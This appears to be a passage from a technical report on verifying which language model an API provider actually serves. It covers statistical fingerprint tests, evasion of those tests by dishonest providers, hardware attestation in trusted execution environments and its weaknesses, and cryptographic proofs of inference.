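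Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 pairs of relay and model. Nine pairs were flagged both times, five only the first time and two only the second. Several of the flags that disappeared had been borderline, so chance may explain their loss. One relay showed a larger change. Its GPT-6 Astra matched the official service in the first round but was about 25 percentage points less accurate in the second. The model sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and at other times answered the same question correctly. This would make sense if the relay sent some requests to an older model.

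Partial substitution is hard to detect. Wu and colleagues simulated it by mixing answers from Astra with answers from Luna, a cheaper GPT-6 model. Their test detected the substitution in only 4% of simulations when Luna supplied a quarter of the answers, and in 77.7% when it supplied half. Newer tests, such as those in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), try to estimate what share of requests a relay sends to a substitute model.

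A relay could also be flagged without having substituted another model. In an early trial, Opus 5 answered 20 of 40 questions correctly, but only 6 when its instructions told it to decline questions it could not answer. A relay that adds its own instructions could therefore make the genuine model look like a worse one. Wu and colleagues do not claim to have identified the model behind any relay.

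Some relays may well add instructions to a customer's request. For one question that OpenAI's API counted as 36 input tokens, three relays reported more than 4,400. The extra tokens might be hidden text or the result of a different way of counting. Wu and colleagues could compare reported usage with the account balance for one of these relays, and it charged the customer for the extra tokens.

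## Newer statistical tests of model identity and their weaknesses

A genuine model can fail the tests used on resellers if someone has given it extra instructions, compressed its weights (the numbers that make up a model file) or changed how randomly it chooses words. Three recent tests handle this problem to different degrees: the rank-based uniformity test, AgentProv and API-TAIL.

### How honest providers' answers differ

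Even the software that runs a model can change its test scores. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on five widely used programs and a reference program. They kept the weights, settings and type of chip the same and turned off deliberate randomness. One small reasoning model answered 78.5% of a set of mathematics questions correctly on the reference program, but only 61.9% on a program called Ollama. This was the largest gap they found. Another model's scores on the same questions varied by less than 0.1 percentage points.

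Pape and colleagues attribute the differences to default settings and small variations in rounding, like those behind the varying answers about Feynman. A moderate drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model was swapped, but the software is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the 47 points on medical questions in the audit of resellers.

Hidden instructions are harder to measure. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the number of input tokens reported by 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, with the number that each model's official format should produce. The counts differed at 44% of the endpoints. This doesn't mean that 44% add hidden instructions, because only nine endpoints consistently reported extra tokens, and five of those reported just one.

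### What counts as the same model

Under the strictest definition, two models are the same only if their weights are identical. A provider that stores each weight slightly less precisely would then be serving a different model, even if nobody could tell from its answers. Identical weights also don't guarantee identical performance, as the mathematics scores show.

An auditor who sees only answers could instead require the same answers with the same probabilities. Model Equality Testing and the rank-based uniformity test use this standard. It suits a researcher who wants to reproduce an experiment, because any change in behaviour could affect the results. It is too strict for accusing a provider of fraud, since one added instruction can change the probabilities.

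API-TAIL uses a broader definition, under which a provider is honest if its answers could have come from the advertised model under any of a list of ordinary settings. Deciding what belongs on the list is difficult. For example, compressing weights from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory they need to about a quarter. The rank-based test is meant to catch 4-bit versions as substitutes, while API-TAIL's list includes them. A provider could largely avoid this dispute by advertising the precision it uses.

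### The rank-based uniformity test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; accepted at ICLR 2026) describes a way to check whether a provider's answers look typical of the advertised model. The auditor asks the provider 100 questions once each and runs a trusted copy of the model 100 times on each question.

The auditor then uses the trusted copy to score every answer. At each point in an answer, the model ranks all the tokens that could come next, from most to least likely. Suppose the three tokens in a short answer from the provider ranked 1st, 1st and 8th. The auditor averages the natural logarithms of these ranks (0, 0 and 2.08) to get a score of 0.69. If 62 of the trusted copy's 100 answers to the same question score lower and 38 score higher, the provider's answer gets a position of 0.62.

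If the provider runs the same model in the same way, its 100 positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model's answers would often be unusual compared with the trusted copy's, so too many positions might fall near 1. To measure how uneven the positions are, the auditor sorts them, compares them with the evenly spaced values 0.005, 0.015 and so on up to 0.995, and adds up the squared differences. The provider fails if a total that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

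The questions come from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the auditor sends each only once, so the provider can't easily recognise the test. Zhu and colleagues measured the test's detection rate as the share of substituted answers rose from 0% to 100%. For 4-bit versions of three models, the average rate over that range was between 39% and 64%, higher than Model Equality Testing's for all three. For 8-bit versions it was only 5% to 13%, hardly better than the 5% expected by chance.

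The rank-based test is less sensitive to formatting than Model Equality Testing, which compares answers character by character. Zhu and colleagues tried both on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, which was leaving out the space at the start of each answer and so shifting every later character by one position. Model Equality Testing reported a difference every time, but only 21% of the time once the space was restored. The rank-based test had reported a difference 19% of the time before the space was restored.

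Added instructions are a bigger problem. The rank-based test reliably detected hidden instructions meant to remove a model's safeguards, but it also flagged all five genuine models that Wang and colleagues gave a harmless customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens.

### AgentProv: which tool a model picks

*AgentProv*, a paper by Wang and colleagues for the 2026 EMNLP conference on language processing, fingerprints a model by the tools it chooses and ignores its wording. A tool is a function that a model can call, for example to add an event to a calendar. In one task, the model has to schedule a team meeting and can use any of four calendar tools, which have different names but identical descriptions. Models tend to acquire stable preferences among such tools in training.

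The auditor gives both the suspect endpoint and a trusted one 20 such tasks, 50 times each, and shuffles the order of the tools every time. Suppose that on one task the trusted model picks "create_event" 30 times and "schedule_meeting" 20 times, while the suspect picks them 20 and 30 times. Each tool's share differs by 0.2, and the squares of the two differences add up to 0.08. The auditor combines the results for all 20 tasks, then uses random reshuffling, as in Model Equality Testing, to check whether the total could be due to chance. The 1,000 requests to an endpoint cost well under a dollar.

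AgentProv, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test each distinguished all 630 pairs of different models that could be formed from 36 open models. AgentProv raised fewer false alarms when Wang and colleagues added instructions to five genuine models. The instructions were a single space, "You are a helpful assistant" and the longer customer-service text. AgentProv wrongly flagged the model in 7% of cases, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing and 53% for the rank-based test.

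These percentages come from only 15 cases, so the 7% represents a single wrongly flagged case. The models were also small. In a further trial, Wang and colleagues gave six models the kind of instructions that agent software uses. AgentProv wrongly flagged two of them, while the other two tests flagged four and all six.

Of nine live endpoints, AgentProv flagged two, the rank-based test flagged seven, and Model Equality Testing flagged eight. Some of the additional flags may have been false alarms caused by hidden instructions, since five of the nine reported extra tokens. But nobody outside the providers knows which models were running, so AgentProv may also have missed real changes. In a controlled trial, AgentProv detected 4-bit compression of a Llama model but not of a Qwen model.

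### API-TAIL: when only some answers are swapped

AgentProv and the rank-based test evaluate a provider's answers as a group, so a provider that uses a different model for one answer in ten may pass. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) looks for individual answers that do not fit.

The auditor again needs a trusted copy of the model, this time to calculate how surprising each answer is. A token's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the trusted copy assigns to it, so a token with a probability of 50% scores 0.69 and one with 1% scores 4.61. Suppose the surprise values in an answer add up to 155, while the expected total, calculated from the trusted copy, is 120 with a standard deviation of 10. The answer then scores (155 − 120) / 10 = 3.5.

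An honest provider might use a higher "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, which would make all its answers more surprising. API-TAIL therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores average about zero. This removes a shift that affects all the answers, but an answer written by another model can still stand out. The auditor then counts the answers that score above 3.

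To decide how many unusual answers are too many, Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations, including various temperatures, compressed versions and penalties for repeating words. They set the limit high enough that the model would stay within it at least 95% of the time under every configuration. For 200 requests, the limit was 5 to 8.

The researchers tested API-TAIL on a Qwen model and a Gemma model, with short and long answers and several substitute models. When a substitute wrote 10% of the 200 answers, API-TAIL detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 live endpoints that the researchers believed were serving the advertised model. They based this belief on the providers' documentation and a short check of the settings, so they could not rule out that some of the 26 were swapping models.

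When Mei and colleagues adjusted the rank-based test and Model Equality Testing to tolerate the same ordinary configurations, neither detected a 10% swap in the main trials. Both adaptations were their own, but the result shows how much sensitivity a test can lose when it is adjusted to avoid flagging honest providers.

API-TAIL failed seriously in one case, when the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served by its developer, and the answers were long. It detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers coming from the substitute.

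API-TAIL also depends on a correct list of ordinary settings. When Mei and colleagues removed repetition penalties from the list, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service 27% of the time on short answers.

### Which tests work on closed models

An outsider cannot run the rank-based test or API-TAIL on GPT-5 or Claude, because both tests need the model's weights.

| Test | What it examines | What the auditor needs | Requests per check |
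|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-based uniformity test | How typical the answers are as a group | The weights | 100 |
| AgentProv | Choices among equivalent tools | The weights or a trusted service | 1,000 |
| API-TAIL | The number of unusually surprising answers | The weights | 200 |

AgentProv can compare a reseller's service with the model maker's own. In one trial, it distinguished nine OpenAI models from each other and found that OpenRouter's version of each matched OpenAI's. But this comparison assumes that OpenAI serves the models it advertises, so it could not detect a substitution by OpenAI itself.

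*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* describes a cheaper test that also works on closed models. The test repeatedly prompts a model for a simple choice, such as a number or a colour. A check of 250 requests cost less than five cents on the four models priced. However, small changes in settings made some genuine models fail. According to the paper, the test alone cannot distinguish a substituted model from added tools or other changes in how a provider serves the model.

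A narrower test can at least avoid most false alarms from one kind of legitimate change. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* flagged a different model in 78% of trials but a slight temperature change in only 8%.

### Providers that set out to deceive

The main difficulty so far has been telling a substitution from an honest change, but a provider that expects an audit can also try to hide one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, evaluated earlier tests against such providers and judged software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable". Tests based on answers needed many requests and missed subtle substitutions. Tests based on the probabilities a model gives each token failed because these probabilities vary even at honest services. Cai and colleagues recommend secure hardware instead.

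Their study came out before the three newer tests, so its conclusions may not apply to them. API-TAIL partly overcomes the criticism, since it can often detect when only 10% of answers have been swapped, using a few hundred requests. But the criticism about subtle substitutions still holds, given the rank-based test's results on 8-bit models and API-TAIL's failure with the earlier Qwen release.

A provider may also be able to imitate a fingerprint. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, found that weaker models could, at low cost, consistently pass as stronger ones on representative fingerprint tests and still answer ordinary questions acceptably. A match is therefore much weaker evidence when a provider has a reason to cheat and knows how auditors test.

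Zhang, Li and Wang also prove that a small model cannot imitate a larger one perfectly on every question, so an auditor with enough resources could in principle expose it. The proof covers a simplified case, with a single block of weights and a limited kind of adjustment, and doesn't establish how many questions the auditor would need.

### What repeated testing adds

Wang and colleagues reply that auditors can keep inventing new tasks with almost no effort, while a cheating provider has to keep up. In their trial, an imitation passed on tasks it had been prepared for but failed on 12 new ones. The result is encouraging, but the trial involved only one pair of models. Zhang, Li and Wang report that imitators can also adapt as the tests change, so new tasks make cheating harder but not impossible.

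Testing can also make cheating less profitable. Suppose an advertised model costs a provider $10 per million tokens to run and a substitute costs $2. Swapping every answer saves $8 per million tokens, but swapping one in ten saves only 80 cents. AgentProv detected GPT-4o-mini being passed off as GPT-4o until the real GPT-4o supplied about half the answers. A provider would have to give up about half its savings to escape this test.

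Repeating a test also helps when each check has a modest chance of success. On short answers, API-TAIL detected a 10% swap to the earlier Qwen release 33% of the time. If the checks are independent, at least one of six would detect the swap 91% of the time. But the highest false-alarm rate in the same setting was 3.5%, so an honest provider could fail at least one of six checks 19% of the time. Requiring at least two failures would reduce this to about 2% and still catch 64% of the swaps.

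Repeating a test does not correct a consistent error. API-TAIL would keep missing the earlier Qwen release on long answers, however many times an auditor ran it. It would also keep flagging one provider that openly adds its own instructions. That provider failed 79% of checks on short answers and 99% on long ones.

These tests are therefore most useful as spot checks on providers that are careless or have unreliable suppliers. Repeated failures give a customer good grounds to ask how the provider has instructed, configured and compressed the model. Passing gives much less assurance if the provider is determined to deceive, especially when the auditor uses published questions.

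## Hardware attestation of the model that is running

A provider determined to deceive may be able to adjust its answers to pass a statistical test, but it has much less control over a statement that a processor signs about the software loaded on it. Cai and colleagues, who judged software-only tests unreliable, proposed in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that providers run their models inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). A TEE is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the owner's own software. Checking the processor's signed statement from another machine is called remote attestation.

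### How a processor vouches for a model

Suppose a researcher wants to test an open model and buys access from a company that hosts it. The company starts a virtual machine, a software version of a whole computer, inside a TEE. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the company's own operating system never holds. Attestation then takes four steps:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software and settings it loads. The result is called the measurement.
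2. The processor signs the measurement with a private key. The chip's maker has certified the matching public key, so a short chain of certificates leads from the signature to the maker's root certificate.
3. The researcher's software follows this chain, then compares the measurement with a value published in advance.
4. If the two match, the software sends the researcher's question.

These steps would not check the model itself. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to models on protected machines, explains that the processor measures only what it loads at startup, while the machine reads the model's weights from disk afterwards. Tinfoil therefore puts a hash of the weights in the measured settings, together with a program that blocks any data that does not match the hash.

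Tinfoil divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 bytes and builds a tree of hashes over them, as a Certificate Transparency log does, so that the machine can check each block of this very large file as it is read. Each hash is 32 bytes, or 1/128 of a block, so the whole tree adds only about 0.8% to the file. With this check, the host cannot load a compressed or retrained model without changing the measurement. This catches even the 8-bit versions that the rank-based test nearly always missed. It also shows that the operator is still using the registered file, which a model hash in a registry cannot do.

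Language models usually run on graphics chips, which need their own check. In Tinfoil's design, the main processor checks a signed report from each Nvidia chip during startup and stops if the check fails. A customer who verifies the main processor's report therefore verifies the graphics chips indirectly.

### Why the connection matters

A signed report by itself shows only that some machine is running the model. A dishonest host could show every customer a genuine report from one machine and answer their questions with a cheaper model on another.

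To prevent this, the protected machine generates a key pair and includes the public key in its signed report. The private key never leaves the machine's protected memory. Before sending anything, the researcher's software confirms that the connection uses the key in the report. Another computer could pass the encrypted messages along, but without the private key it could not read them or answer in the protected machine's place. An impostor with an old copy of the report would fail for the same reason.

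An ordinary web certificate doesn't give this assurance, because the domain's owner can use its key on any machine.

### The cost in speed

Cai and colleagues tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip and described the overhead of a trusted execution environment (TEE) as "modest". In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and Copik measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput (text produced per second) on H100 chips. The loss shrank when the machine handled more requests together or longer inputs.

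Newer chips can lose less performance when protection is on. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that Nvidia's B200 lost about 1% to 3% with well-chosen settings, but 30% to 40% with some standard software. The calculations ran at full speed. The extra time went into encrypting what the chips send each other, including every instruction from the main processor to a graphics chip. Sending one instruction took 15.7 microseconds with protection on and 3.45 with it off.

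In a simplified model that sent about 181 instructions for each step of text generation, protection made a step take 2.41 times as long. When the software bundled the instructions, a step took 1.04 times as long. The large slowdowns therefore come mostly from the software, and a competent host can fix them.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Nvidia, which reports similar results, sells the chips, so both have a stake in the results. Still, each comparison used the same machine with protection on and off, which makes the low figures credible for the configurations they tested. They did not measure startup or attestation time. Tinfoil reports that checking the weights made loading them from a fast disk take about 80% longer, but a server normally loads them only when it starts.

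### What Tinfoil's customers can check

For each release of its service, Tinfoil publishes a file on GitHub that lists the top hash of the model's weights and the software that runs with it. An automated process builds that software, calculates the expected measurement and records it in a public log that nobody can alter without detection.

Tinfoil gives customers software that makes the checks before sending a question. The software first verifies a router, a program that runs in its own TEE and forwards questions to the machine running the model. The router checks that machine in the same way and repeats the check periodically. By contrast, Nguyen and Husain's simulated system checked only the first agent a request reached and did not recheck agents further along.

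A customer can confirm several things about the service:

- The router is running on a genuine protected processor, according to a certificate chain that ends at the chip's maker, AMD.
- The router's software is the version Tinfoil published, and the source code is open to inspection.
- The connection ends inside the protected machine.
- The router has accepted a particular release of the model. The router provides a list of accepted releases, and each answer names the machine that produced it.
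- The weights of an open model match its developer's release. To check this, the customer downloads the same release, runs Tinfoil's free tool and compares the top hash. In Tinfoil's own test, the tool took over 13 minutes to process Kimi K2, a 554-gigabyte model.

Customers may not be able to contact the model's machine directly, because it restricts incoming connections. They then rely on the router to check the machine, which is reasonable because the router's code is public and included in the router's measurement. Tinfoil keeps its billing and account software private, but says this software receives only token counts, not questions or answers.

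The router accepts Tinfoil's latest published release of a model. If Tinfoil replaced a model with a more compressed version and published the new hash, the automatic checks would pass. The public log would record the change, but someone would still have to notice it. The certificates for 1.1.1.1 were in public logs for over a year before anyone noticed them. A successful check therefore shows that the model matches Tinfoil's current published hash, which may differ from the one a customer examined last month.

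### Closed models and resellers

Anyone can calculate the expected hash of an open model, but only the maker of a closed model can supply its hash. Tinfoil's system also works with private weights, and lets users confirm that they get the same model every time without seeing its weights. If OpenAI served GPT-5 this way, researchers could detect an unannounced change to the weights. But they would have to take OpenAI's word that the published hash belonged to GPT-5, and they couldn't inspect the weights for hidden flaws.

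Attestation would help less with resellers that claim to offer GPT-5. Even an honest reseller does not have the model's weights, so attestation from its own processor could show at most that its software forwards questions unaltered to the right address.

### The chip maker as the root of trust

Attestation makes the chip's maker the root of trust. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), Song objects that customers must then trust the maker's root keys, the software built into its chips and the chips' resistance to leaks. Song adds that the method depends on particular chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A chip maker is also harder to replace than a certificate authority. When browsers stopped trusting Entrust, its customers could get certificates elsewhere, but a host that lost confidence in its processors would have to buy or rent different machines.

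*TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from the protected environments of recent Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that their work also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics chips, because that attestation relies on the main processor. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside a laboratory.

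In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD states that physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection and that it plans no fix. Intel likewise keeps its earlier "out of scope" position in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025).

This position is defensible if the customer is worried about remote hackers, but much less so if the customer wants to check the host, which may own the machine. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that attestation reports do not identify the cloud provider. A valid report could come from a server in a guarded data centre or one in the host's own office.

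Renting from a large cloud company makes cheating harder, because the host would need help from someone with physical access to the server. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation endorse the machines in its care, so that a customer can tell where a report comes from. The customer would then have to trust that organisation as well as the chip maker. Restricting physical access isn't always enough. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors.

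### Cryptographic proofs of the computation

A provider can avoid relying on a chip maker by proving mathematically that a particular model produced an answer. It first publishes a commitment, a short value that identifies the model's exact weights as a hash identifies a file. It then sends a proof with each answer, which the customer can check without having the weights or repeating the whole calculation.

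Such proofs rely on how easy it is to catch a false equation at a random point. Suppose a provider claims that (x + 2)(x + 3) equals x² + 6x + 6. The customer picks x = 10 and gets 156 on the left and 166 on the right, so the claim is false. The correct expansion is x² + 5x + 6, which matches the false one only at x = 0. If the customer picks at random from a billion values that include 0, the false claim has a one-in-a-billion chance of passing the check. Proof systems turn the model's calculations into much larger equations of this kind and check them at random points.

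The drawback is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as a way to show that a response came from the model a provider committed to. The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a system for models whose weights are public.

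| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Length of text | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Cost compared with running the model normally | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of the proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check the proof | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |

The FlashProve figures come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The overheads of FlashProve and Sable are not directly comparable, because FlashProve's baseline is an ordinary server running the same model, while Sable's is Solberg's own program for a modified version of Qwen. But both are far above the few per cent that a well-configured TEE adds.

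Even so, the absolute price of a proof is falling. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, and calculates that zkLLM, an older system, takes 40 to 64 times as long per parameter and token. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B.

By default, FlashProve checks only one token per proof, according to Solberg. Sable checks the whole reply, but each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model.

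Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because the rounding that made the Feynman answers vary would interfere with an exact proof. The replacement does not always behave like the original. Sable's version of Qwen chose the same next token at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Song regards this as a more basic problem than cost, since the proof covers a model that the provider may not normally serve. A provider could serve the whole-number version to everyone, but its customers would have to accept the change.

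Song's own system instead checks randomly chosen parts of the normal model's computation. At its default settings, it is not guaranteed to catch a provider that skips slightly less than half of that computation. Proving one response from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters still took about seven and a half minutes.

Cryptographic proofs also require some trust. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's paper, formally verified protocol and working code all match. Customers of a closed model must also trust its maker to publish the right commitment, just as they must with the hash in an attestation report.
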